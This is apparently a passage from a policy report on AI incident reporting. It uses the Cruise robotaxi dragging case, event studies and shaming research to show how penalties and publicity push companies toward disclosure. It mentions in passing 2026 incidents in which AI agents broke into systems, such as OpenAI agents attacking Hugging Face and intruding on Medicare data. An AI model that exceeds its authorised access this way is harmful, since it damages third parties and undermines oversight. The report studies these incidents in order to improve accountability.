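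A company that sets its own deadlines can also choose ones it expects to meet, and move a difficult case to a slower track. If it misses a deadline anyway, it pays no fine. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks (Rugaber and colleagues quote both).

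A published promise may still change a developer's incentives a little. In the earlier worked example, reporting costs a developer $10 million, and silence carries a 20 per cent chance of losing $30 million. If the developer has promised to report, customers may punish it more harshly if its silence is discovered. But reporting would be cheaper only if the total loss on discovery exceeded $50 million. Breaking the promise would probably not add more than $20 million to the loss if customers never relied on it.

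The flagging system could matter more because it makes discovery more likely. Once an employee has flagged a case, several people know about it and a court or regulator can demand the record. If this raised the chance of discovery from 20 to 40 per cent, the expected cost of silence would rise to $12 million and the developer would do better to report. The effect depends on employees being willing to flag cases and, if necessary, speak to someone outside the company.

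### How a promise becomes enforceable

The law can sometimes penalize a company for breaking a voluntary promise, for example through the ban on deceptive business practices. Suppose a developer tells customers that it publishes simple incidents within six business days, then holds back twenty of them for months while repeating the claim. The Federal Trade Commission could bring a deception case, and a state could use its own consumer law, as California has done against OpenAI.

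Proving the case would be harder because OpenAI's rules allow delays for legal and security reasons, so a late report does not by itself break them. An investigator would need to know when an employee flagged each incident, which track staff chose and why they waited. That evidence is all inside the company, so the case would probably have to start with a subpoena or a whistleblower.

A statute can make the promise binding more directly. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the framework that California's law requires and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice. California can therefore seek penalties if OpenAI fails to follow the framework. In the EU, a broken promise could help the AI Office show that a developer had not met its duties under the AI Act.

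The September deadlines are in a separate document from the framework. In the framework, OpenAI promises to consider whether its voluntary commitments make outreach advisable, and it could do that and still publish late. Missing the six-day deadline would therefore not clearly violate California's law. If OpenAI copied the deadline into the framework, missing it could lead to a penalty, so its lawyers would have good reason to object.

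This conflicts with the advice to make commitments precise. A precise promise is easier for the public to check but also easier for a regulator to enforce, so companies have a reason to stay vague. Legislators could avoid the problem by setting minimum contents for every framework, including a threshold for reporting incidents. Developers could then promise more, but could not reduce their legal risk by promising less.

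## Cruise: penalties for an incomplete report to regulators

Regulators have punished one AI company for an incomplete incident report. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise contacted several government agencies within hours but did not tell them that the car had dragged her. It later paid $2.1 million in fines, but losing its California permits three weeks after the accident cost it far more.

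### What Cruise knew and what it told people

At about 9.29 pm, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing, threw her into the path of the Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what followed, and Cruise (2024) published the findings. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors.

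The first news reports blamed Cruise and did not mention the Nissan, and Cruise's managers set out to correct them. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. They did not yet know this was wrong. At 3.45 am an engineer, Matt Wood, told colleagues in a staff chat channel that the car had moved again with the woman under it. At 6 am more than 100 people attended a crisis meeting where staff discussed the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6.45.

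The leaders decided not to change the company's public statement because, one participant recalled, "we would lose credibility by editing" it. Into the afternoon, staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a "complete stop" and showed them a video that ended before the dragging. On 5 October, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise directly about the dragging. Cruise did not reply, and Forbes reported the dragging the next day, citing a local politician.

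Cruise's managers thought they had a greater obligation to regulators than to the press. They planned to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, let "the video speak for itself" and answer any questions. The table shows what happened on 3 October.

| Audience | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | 10.30 am | The video failed before the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise sent the full video at 1.40 pm |
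| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | 11.30 am | Most Cruise staff recall playing the full video, with glitches. The DMV says the footage ended at the first stop |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services | About 12.30 pm | Cruise described the accident by telephone without mentioning the dragging |
| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | 3.30 pm | The video played properly. Officials noticed the second movement and asked about it |

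The last meeting shows that the video could reveal the dragging if it played without interruption, but viewers still had to spot it in one of nine camera views. The mayor's transport adviser saw the video that morning and, according to a Cruise employee, noticed the car moving again but did not ask about the dragging. Telling officials about the dragging would have been more reliable than showing them the video.

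Cruise's staff had expected questions about the dragging. Notes from a preparatory meeting record the deputy general counsel calling it the "biggest issue candidly". When the DMV did not raise it, one participant reportedly told colleagues that they were lucky. Cruise did not give the full video to the DMV until 13 October, or to the CPUC until 19 October. The CPUC's analyst said in a sworn statement, filed by the CPUC (2023), that Cruise had told her the car stopped immediately, and she denied Cruise's claim that it had offered to show her the video.

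The written reports are harder to excuse, because NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on its form. Cruise left the first report to a paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging. Company policy required the deputy general counsel to approve the report. The paralegal filed it at 2.37 pm, about an hour after Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for updates, misread a reply about the woman's medical condition and wrote that there were none. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to.

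### Mistake or concealment

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. The best argument for this conclusion is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the first day and showed it to city officials it distrusted. Cruise could hardly expect to hide the dragging from the DMV after that, and the DMV did learn of it from another agency.

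Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". This is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' conclusion, although the charge concerned a written report, while the lawyers had considered Cruise's conduct as a whole, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. But the lawyers were not independent. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that their clients included General Motors and that their report omits General Motors' internal discussions. The lawyers also did not interview the regulators.

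Even so, they produced a detailed record of who knew what. METR's review of the Hugging Face breach could not do this because its terms excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident. Publication was also not entirely Cruise's choice. On 12 January 2024, a CPUC judge ordered Cruise to file the report by the end of the month, and Cruise released it on the 25th. Cruise might have published the report anyway, but after the order it could no longer keep it private.

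### The penalties

| Date | Authority | Penalty | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV | Immediate suspension of driverless permits | None |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | Settlement over withheld information | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | Consent order with two years of extra oversight | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Three-year deferred prosecution agreement | $500,000 |

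The DMV said it suspended Cruise's permits because the car's behaviour raised doubts about the safety of the whole fleet, and because Cruise's failure to mention the dragging had made it harder for the department to assess the danger. Full disclosure might therefore not have prevented the suspension, but the omission still seems to have strongly influenced the decision. A highway patrol official who attended the DMV's meetings told Cruise that officials felt "punked", and a consultant reported that the DMV was angry because it believed it had not seen the full video.

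The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) noted that Cruise's permission to carry passengers depended on its DMV permit, so Cruise lost both at once. The ruling accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and of misleading the public in a blog post that claimed it had "proactively shared information" with regulators.

Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle. It eventually paid $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum. The commission's ruling had also cited a provision allowing up to $100,000 per offence, or $1.5 million over 15 days. The CPUC's *Monthly Activity Report* (2024) records that the commission accepted the modified settlement on 20 June. According to SFist (2024), the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation.

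Besides a financial penalty, NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to submit a plan to improve its crash reporting, meet the agency every 90 days, and report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations. Regular mileage figures would let NHTSA calculate how often crashes happened. Cruise also had to correct four reports about other, less serious crashes.

In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California listed the publication of Cruise's internal findings among its reasons for agreeing to defer criminal prosecution. Cruise will avoid a trial if it keeps to the agreement for three years.

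Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist, nearly four times the three fines combined. That payment settled her claim over the accident, and Cruise would probably have had to make it no matter how honestly it reported the accident.

### How the fines compare with losing the permits

Three days after the suspension, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations across the United States. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives. A year after the accident, Cruise was still testing its cars with safety drivers, according to Claims Journal's *GM's Cruise Gets More Oversight After Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024).

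In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and the three fines together came to less than one day of those savings.

The suspension was one of several reasons General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. General Motors cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, and Cruise had been making heavy losses before the accident. The suspension added to those losses and weakened Cruise against its rival Waymo, which kept carrying passengers while Cruise earned no driverless fares. Cruise itself decided to pause service nationwide, saying this would help rebuild public trust, so some of the damage was reputational.

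Bad publicity alone did not take Cruise's driverless cars off the road in San Francisco. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, and Cruise kept running the cars there for another 18 days, until the DMV ordered a suspension that stopped them immediately. Eighteen days is a short test, though, and the first story rested on a politician's claim that Cruise had not confirmed.

The DMV suspended the permits 22 days after the accident, while the authorities that imposed fines took 8 to 14 months.

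### The federal crash-reporting order

The consent order and the criminal charge were both based on a reporting duty that NHTSA created in June 2021. Its Standing General Order requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and some involving driver-assistance systems, which leave a human responsible for driving. A driverless car's crash had to be reported if it caused injury or property damage and the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

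Under the version in force in 2023, a company had one day to report a serious crash and had to file an update on the tenth day. If it learned anything materially new later, it had to update the report by the middle of the following month. Each day of non-compliance counts as a separate violation, so the possible penalty grew throughout the month that Cruise's omission lasted.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they must report a minor crash of an automated vehicle only if the property damage exceeds $1,000. Under the new deadline, Cruise's first report would have been due on 7 October, the day after the Forbes article. The extra days might have let the paralegal find out about the dragging. But if a fault affects a whole fleet, another car could injure someone during those four extra days. Requiring a brief notice within a day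 and a full account later, as Arnold and Llerena propose for AI, would avoid that trade-off.

NHTSA publishes data from the reports, unlike the authorities that receive AI incident reports in California and the EU. Anyone can download the date, place and type of each crash. But a company can ask NHTSA to withhold the written narrative, where Cruise left out the dragging, as confidential business information. The public data also lack mileage, so a company may have more crashes only because it drove further.

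California strengthened its rules while federal rules became looser. In November 2024, the CPUC (2024) extended its reporting requirements to some incidents without a collision.

### How far the lesson carries over to general AI models

Developers of general AI models need no permit to operate in the United States, so no US agency can stop them as quickly as the DMV stopped Cruise. California asked a court to order changes at OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face breach. The EU's AI Office can request that a developer withdraw a model, but a withdrawal would affect everyone who uses it, and regulators may hesitate to request one over a failed internal test. Suspending only the kind of test that went wrong would be closer to the DMV's action, which still allowed Cruise to test cars with safety drivers.

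The threat of losing a permit did not make Cruise report fully either. The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC's Expanded Service* (2023) had approved an expansion of its service on 10 August, and Cruise was due to discuss a larger fleet with the DMV's director the day after the accident. Cruise needed the DMV's goodwill and called the department at 12.45 am, but the later briefing left out the most important fact.

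Cruise also had little hope of hiding the dragging. Police, firefighters and bystanders had been at the scene, and Cruise's staff knew that videos on social media showed where the car had finally stopped. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, discovery was almost certain and would bring an enormous loss, so a full report was clearly the better choice. But this holds only if a company knows what it has done. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew about the dragging, but the person who wrote the reports did not. OpenAI had a similar problem before the Hugging Face breach. Heavier penalties can fix such gaps only indirectly, by giving managers a reason to act.

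The definition of a reportable event is easier to copy. Cruise had to file a report because a driverless car had injured someone. It didn't have to decide whether the accident demonstrated what California's AI law calls a "materially increased catastrophic risk". An AI law could use a similarly plain trigger, such as an agent entering a computer system without the owner's permission. It could also require an account of what happened before, during and after the event, as NHTSA's form did. That requirement made Cruise's omission easy to prove. California's form for AI incidents is much less specific, so a developer could leave out a lot without clearly breaking the rules.

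AI incidents are often harder to discover than the Cruise accident, which left an injured person in the street. Forbes reported the dragging four days after the accident, whereas the Australian government apparently learned of the Medicare intrusion only because OpenAI reported it. When discovery is that unlikely, fines the size of Cruise's would do little to deter a company from staying silent.

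Concealing an incident can be a crime even when no permit is involved and no one is injured. *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes how Uber admitted that its staff had hidden a data breach from the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the company's security at the time. If OpenAI or Anthropic deliberately hid an incident from the commission's current investigation, prosecutors could pursue the concealment even if no AI law had required a report, but this risk arises only after an agency has begun an inquiry.

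## Studies comparing reputational losses with legal penalties

Cruise lost its permits, paid fines and lost public trust within about a year, so the cost of the lost trust cannbe separated from its other losses. Economists have tried to separate these losses by studying the share prices of hundreds of companies. Among American companies that falsified their accounts, the loss of reputation cost about 7.5 times as much as all fines and legal settlements. Among polluters, the loss of reputation was too small to distinguish from zero. Its size seems to depend mainly on whether a company harmed the people it does business with.

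### How an event study works

An event study estimates what a piece of news cost a company from the unusual movement of its share price. Researchers use earlier trading to work out how the share normally moves with the market, then predict its return on the day of the news. The gap between the actual and predicted returns is the abnormal return. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, use a standard version:

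abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move.

Suppose a newspaper reveals that a company worth $1 billion cheated its customers and overstated its assets. Its shares fall 13 per cent that day, while the market falls 2 per cent. If β is 1.5 and α is zero, the shares would have fallen 3 per cent anyway. The abnormal return is therefore −10 per cent, a loss of $100 million.

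Some of that loss has nothing to do with trust. Investors expect the company to pay $20 million in fines and damages. They also learn that it has $10 million less in assets than it claimed. If investors value companies in this industry at 1.5 times their assets, the false accounts had inflated the share price by $15 million in total, and that would have disappeared even if everyone forgave the company. The rest is the reputational loss:

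$100 million − $20 million − $15 million = $65 million

The last figure is what remains after the subtractions, so it can include costs other than lost trust. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) counts managers' time spent on an investigation and the cost of new controls as reputational losses. If a regulator suspended a company's permit, as California did to Cruise, the lost business would also be included unless researchers subtracted it. The method also requires a share price, so it does not work for a privately held AI developer.

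### False accounts

Karpoff and colleagues collected all 585 enforcement actions that US authorities brought over false accounts between 1978 and 2002, and had enough data to break down the losses of 384 companies. On average, these companies lost 38 per cent of their market value over the days when news of their cases came out.

The 384 companies together lost $152.5 billion. Corrections to inflated share prices account for 24.5 per cent of this, and fines and shareholder lawsuits for 8.8 per cent. The remaining two-thirds, about $101.5 billion, is the estimated loss of reputation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

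A few very large companies account for much of the total loss. The average loss was $397 million, but the median was $21 million. The main finding does not depend on the largest companies, since reputation makes up an even larger share of the loss, 92 per cent, when Karpoff and colleagues use medians. Most companies paid little or nothing in legal penalties, and regulators fined only 47 of the 585.

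Karpoff and colleagues think the reputational loss was so large because false accounts undermine a company's credibility with customers, suppliers and investors. Companies that spent on research or had many intangible assets tended to lose more of their value through reputational damage. This fits the theory that trust matters most where a contract cannot easily specify what the buyer will get, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak.

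### Pollution

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost significant value, but the losses were about the size of their legal penalties. This suggests that damage to their reputations added little. One possible reason is that pollution often harms people who have never bought anything from the polluter.

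*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69 per cent over two days when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58 per cent when the first report was of formal charges. Companies lost more value when the eventual fine or damages award was larger, but the type of environmental harm made no clear difference. Investors seem to have been estimating what the company would have to pay rather than reacting to the harm.

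Legal penalties averaged 2.26 per cent of a company's market value, yet share value fell by an average of only 0.62 per cent. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the research, suggests why the fall was smaller than the penalties. In half of its 283 cases, the first newspaper report announced a settlement. Share prices hardly moved on those reports, probably because investors already knew about the case. When the 2005 study excludes such cases, it attributes about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but that estimate is still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

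Attitudes to pollution may have changed since 2000, and Mirova suggests that social media and sustainable investing could have made reputational losses larger. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) tested more recent violations and found that share prices fell by less than before, with no significant reputational penalty on average. They also confirmed the original result for the older period, but Wehrly had worked on the original study, so the confirmation was not fully independent.

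### British financial misconduct

In the American studies, news of a case can emerge over several years, as a company admits a problem, regulators investigate and shareholders sue. Researchers may therefore miss the day when investors first heard a rumour, or confuse the effect of the case with that of other news.

Britain offered a cleaner test because, until about 2011, its financial regulators normally announced a case only when it was over, and gave the fine and any compensation in the same statement. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare, so investors did not have to guess at later damages. Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements from January 2001 to January 2011. They kept the 83 that concerned listed companies, then removed those where news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else had happened at the same time, which left 40 cases.

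Share values fell by an average of 1.68 per cent over three days. Fines came to 0.15 per cent of market value and compensation to 0.12 per cent, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41 per cent. This loss was about nine times the fines, the ratio people usually quote, and about five times the fines and compensation together.

More importantly, the reputational loss differed by type of victim. In the 26 cases where the company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products, the loss was 2.31 per cent of market value. In the other 14, where it had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to check for money laundering, share values rose slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance.

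| Conduct | Cases | Average change in share value | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accounts, US | 384 companies, 1978–2002 | −38% | Two-thirds of the total loss |
| Misconduct harming customers or investors, UK | 26, 2001–2011 | −2.62% | 2.31% of market value |
| Misconduct harming outsiders, UK | 14, 2001–2011 | +0.24%, not significant | None detected |
| Pollution, US | 478, 1980–2000 | −1.69% on an allegation, −1.58% on charges | About a fifth of the loss, not significant |

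Armour and colleagues studied only 40 cases, and the 14 involving harm to outsiders were too few to reliably detect a reputational loss of 1 per cent. When they restored most of the cases they had removed, for a total of 80, the average fall shrank to 0.92 per cent. The gap between the two groups remained, but the evidence for a fall among companies that harmed customers or investors became less consistent. The British study is therefore better evidence that reputational loss depends on who was harmed than of how much a company loses.

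### Why harm to outsiders costs less

The usual explanation is that people can punish a company only if they do business with it. Cheated customers can buy elsewhere, and lenders who discover false accounts can charge more interest. In the 1999 paper on pollution, Karpoff and colleagues give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream lose their catch, but they are not the company's customers. Its customers still get the same product at the same price, so they have little reason of their own to leave.

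The same paper mentions possible exceptions, such as customers boycotting a polluter on principle or local people opposing its next factory. If the company falsified its pollution records, customers might also wonder what else it had falsified. These reactions occur, but the share-price evidence suggests that they are usually too small to cost the company much.

Legal penalties therefore need to be larger when the victims are outsiders. Wehrly's *CEJS Fellowship Summary* explains that, in theory, the legal and reputational penalties together should equal the harm to society. Suppose a company causes $50 million of harm and is certain to be caught. If the victims are its customers and their departure costs it $40 million, a legal penalty of $10 million is enough. If the victims are outsiders and no customers leave, the legal penalty has to be $50 million.

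An article on VoxEU about the British study likewise concludes that penalties should be much greater for harm to outsiders. In the study's sample, investors did not punish companies that had harmed outsiders, and those companies also paid less in total fines and compensation, at 0.19 per cent of market value against 0.31 per cent for companies that had harmed customers or investors. Their fines were a little higher, at 0.19 per cent against 0.13 per cent, but they paid no compensation.

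### Data breaches

The victims of a data breach may or may not be customers of the breached company. A shop's customers can stop shopping there if hackers steal their records, but people whose records are stolen from a data broker may never have heard of the company.

The British sample included companies that had failed to protect customers' confidential information. Armour and colleagues grouped them with companies whose other failures did not clearly raise profits, such as carrying out customers' orders late. The reputational losses in this group were not significantly smaller than those of companies that had profited from mis-selling or misleading advertisements. Customers and investors may therefore punish carelessness about as much as profitable misconduct, but the comparison rests on 26 cases, only some of which involved confidential data.

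A company that suffers a breach can also present itself as the victim of a crime. Yan and colleagues (2024) examined how companies' responses to data breaches affected the tone of their press coverage, replicating an earlier study of harmful products. FORRT's *Managing the Message*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the result as mixed. Yan and colleagues concluded that companies should respond differently to misfortune than to misconduct, so advice drawn from product scandals may not apply to breaches. Press coverage is only an indirect measure of financial loss, since a company can keep its customers despite bad coverage.

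AI incidents make this distinction even harder to draw. The attack in July was a misfortune for Hugging Face, but OpenAI cannot easily call it one, because the company ran the test and its own agents carried out the attack.

### Apologies and early disclosure

Companies can also try to win back trust after a scandal. *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility* (Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues) classified 21,932 press releases companies issued before and after major violations such as oil spills. Companies did more to improve their image after a violation, but mostly in ways that did not benefit the people they had harmed. They aimed these efforts at consumers whatever the violation had been, and share prices rose in response.

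One would expect this if companies lose money only when their trading partners leave, because they would then gain more by reassuring customers than by compensating victims. Later penalties also fell less for companies that took more of these steps, so the steps are a poor sign of reform.

The study of false accounts shows little sign that early disclosure reduces the fall in a company's share price. When a company itself disclosed an accounting irregularity, its shares fell by an average of 25.5 per cent in one day. The average for all the events that first drew regulators' attention, including auditors' resignations and unusual trading, was 25.2 per cent. Karpoff and colleagues conclude that the market reacted similarly whether or not the company had disclosed the problem itself.

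Honesty may still benefit companies, because the study covers only those that later faced an enforcement action. It therefore excludes any that confessed early, fixed the problem and heard nothing more from regulators. Some companies in the sample may also have confessed only because an auditor or journalist was about to expose them.

Shares fell by 15 per cent on average when regulators first revealed a case that was still open, compared with 6.7 per cent when they announced a case and its resolution together. Karpoff and colleagues suggest that the resolved cases were less serious or left investors with less to worry about. If uncertainty explains part of the difference, a developer has some incentive to finish its investigation before disclosing anything. OpenAI apologised for this kind of delay in the Medicare case.

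### Objections to the estimates

The estimate of reputational loss might include ordinary business losses. A bank that has to stop selling an unsuitable product loses the profits from it, even if customers trust the bank as much as before. Armour and colleagues tested this by comparing misconduct that clearly raised profits with misconduct that did not, and found no significant difference in the losses. They also argue that lost profits could not explain why the result depended so strongly on who the victim was.

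Researchers rarely know how much companies also spend on lawyers. Karpoff and colleagues reply that even if defence costs equalled all fines and settlements, reputation would still account for more than half of the loss from false accounts. When they made a much larger correction for inflated share prices, the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. Reputation also made up 73 per cent of the loss among the 194 companies that survived, so the results were not due to companies that were already failing.

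Even so, the false-accounting figures are probably too high for a typical scandal. The sample leaves out investigations that regulators dropped, which presumably involved weaker evidence or smaller offences. Armour and colleagues cite Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017), who studied a large number of corporate lawsuits and found smaller reputational losses, perhaps because their sample included less serious cases.

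A harder objection to answer is that the news in these studies often comes from a regulator. Investors learned from every British announcement that an official body had investigated the company and found it at fault. Without that finding, they might have believed the company's denial. City AM's *Credible deterrence* reports that the British regulator deliberately uses publicity as an enforcement tool. It also cites the sharp rise in fines since the study period as a reason to doubt that the nine-to-one ratio still holds.

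In the American accounting study, share prices fell most, by about 25 per cent, on the first bad news, usually before any regulator had announced anything. They fell by another 9.6 per cent on average when regulators made their first official disclosure. Publicity can therefore hurt a company before the authorities act. But investors probably expected the authorities to act, so the study cannot show what the same news would cost a company if no regulator could act on it. AI developers were in nearly that position before August 2026.

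All these studies also cover only misconduct that came to light. Karpoff and colleagues roughly estimated the chance of being caught by comparing the number of enforcement actions with the number of companies that corrected their published accounts. There were about 40 per cent as many actions as companies, or 80 per cent if half of the corrections were innocent. But a company that successfully hides a fraud never corrects its accounts, so the true chance could be much lower. Karpoff and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how large legal penalties should be without a reliable figure.

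Finally, a large fall in a company's share price does not prove that the threat of such losses makes companies behave better. A manager who expects never to be caught, or to have left the company before the problem is discovered, may ignore a loss that falls on shareholders. Evidence about deterrence has to come from what companies do after the rules or the publicity change.

### AI incidents that harmed strangers

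Most known victims of the 2026 incidents were not doing business with the developer, at least in the interaction that harmed them. The moderator of the German wiki had not hired OpenAI's agents, and the Philadelphia police had not asked Claude for tips. Hugging Face's case is less clear, because OpenAI was one of its customers. Hugging Face could have stopped serving OpenAI, but losing one supplier would probably hurt OpenAI far less than losing many of its own customers. The people whose datasets the agents accessed had an even less direct connection to OpenAI.

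If AI follows the same pattern as pollution and money laundering, developers should lose little money through lost trust after these incidents. But the comparison with pollution is imperfect, because an AI developer's customers may be buying an agent closely related to the one that misbehaved, while an electroplater's customers do not receive the chemicals it dumps. A company about to give an agent access to its files has a selfish reason to care that a similar agent broke into someone else's server.

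Customers have more reason to worry about the Medicare breach than about Gemini's intrusions, because the breach happened during ordinary work rather than in a hacking test. Some buyers may even take a successful break-in as a sign that the model is capable.

A developer could lose more from concealing an incident than from the incident itself. A company that tells customers its agents are under control while hiding evidence that they are not has misled the people it trades with, even if the agents harmed only strangers. In this respect it resembles a company that falsified its accounts more than one that polluted. However, investors rely on accounts to value a company, and few rely on incident reports that way, so the loss would probably be much smaller than in the accounting study.

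The pattern also changes the earlier calculation about self-reporting, in which reporting an incident cost the developer $10 million and having it discovered cost $30 million. Suppose the victims are strangers, customers barely react, and both figures are a tenth as large. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of $0.6 million and reporting costs $1 million, so the developer still stays silent. But a penalty for concealment now has to exceed only $2 million, instead of $20 million, to make reporting cheaper. A modest fine could therefore get such incidents reported. It would do much less to prevent them, because the developer would still have no financial reason to spend more than $1 million on avoiding one.

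## Studies of whether forced publicity changes company behaviour

After the US workplace safety regulator publicised one company's violations, its inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at similar workplaces nearby. Injuries fell by 13 per cent at mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports. Laws that made companies tell people about data breaches reduced identity theft by about 6 per cent, though some of that reduction probably came from people protecting themselves. In all three cases, a law or a regulator forced the publicity. Aviation regulators instead offer confidentiality and limited immunity to people who report near misses.

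### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases named the company, described its violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications.

The companies that get the worst press are usually also the most dangerous, so simply comparing them with other companies would be misleading. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) avoided this problem by comparing companies fined just above and just below the threshold at which OSHA became more likely to publicise a fine. Companies fined $41,000 and $39,000, for example, are otherwise much alike. OSHA had not announced the threshold, so companies had no reason to negotiate their fines down to just below it. In an earlier draft, Johnson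 (2017) checked for a cluster of fines there and found none.

Johnson then looked at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near companies just above the threshold than near companies just below it. But the regional offices did not always follow the rule, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. The effect of a release itself is therefore larger:

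0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

The effect was 73 per cent of the average of 2.3. It was weaker over longer distances, at about 30 per cent for all workplaces within 50 kilometres, and the 2017 draft found no effect in other industries. The draft also found 47 per cent fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents near companies just above the threshold, so the improvement went beyond paperwork.

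Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. An earlier draft put the number at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometres. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) said that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved 75 per cent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. An area that size can contain hundreds of workplaces, so even a modest improvement at each adds up to a large total.

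Employers seem to have feared their workers' reaction. Johnson found that a press release led to 1.8 fewer violations per inspection within 10 kilometres in areas where unions were relatively common, but found no effect in areas with few unions. Customers can react too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. Johnson recalls a former OSHA head saying that companies' lawyers had told him their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

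The 73 per cent figure is imprecise, and within Johnson's margin of error the true reduction could be less than a fifth or nearly all violations. OSHA had inspected and fined the companies on both sides of the threshold, so the study measures what publicity adds to a fine of about $40,000 and provides little evidence about publicity without enforcement. A company's own blog post about a failure that no regulator has investigated might have much less effect on its competitors.

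### Safety records that were already public

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress responded with a disclosure rule for mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) requires them to list safety violations, related penalties and deaths in their regular financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, the owner must also announce it within four business days.

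*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) examines a rule that made some mine owners include safety records in their financial reports. Most of this information was already on a government website, so the study could measure what happens when known facts reach a wider audience. A 2016 draft compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to follow the rule with about 23,500 whose owners did not, using records from 2002 to 2013. After the rule took effect, safety violations in the first group fell by 11 per cent relative to the second. Injuries fell by 13 per cent on the same comparison, which is roughly one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 workers.

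Coal mines covered by the rule also produced about 7 per cent less coal per hour of work, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labour costs by 0.9 per cent of revenue. This suggests that companies changed how they worked, because a mine that only improved its paperwork would have no reason to slow down.

The number of minor violations, which companies did not have to report, fell. It should have risen if inspectors had instead become more lenient and recorded serious violations as minor ones once they knew that serious ones would appear in a company's financial report.

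The main weakness is that the disaster itself may have frightened large listed companies more than private ones. Christensen and colleagues tested this with a 2006 safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. Listed and private companies did not diverge after that law. This eases the concern but does not rule it out, since the 2010 explosion killed about twice as many people as the accidents behind the earlier law.

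Republishing the information made a difference even though it was already public. The website listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary, so working out a parent company's record took effort. The financial reports gave investors that record, and senior managers had to sign them. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company told investors about an imminent danger as when the danger appeared only on the website.

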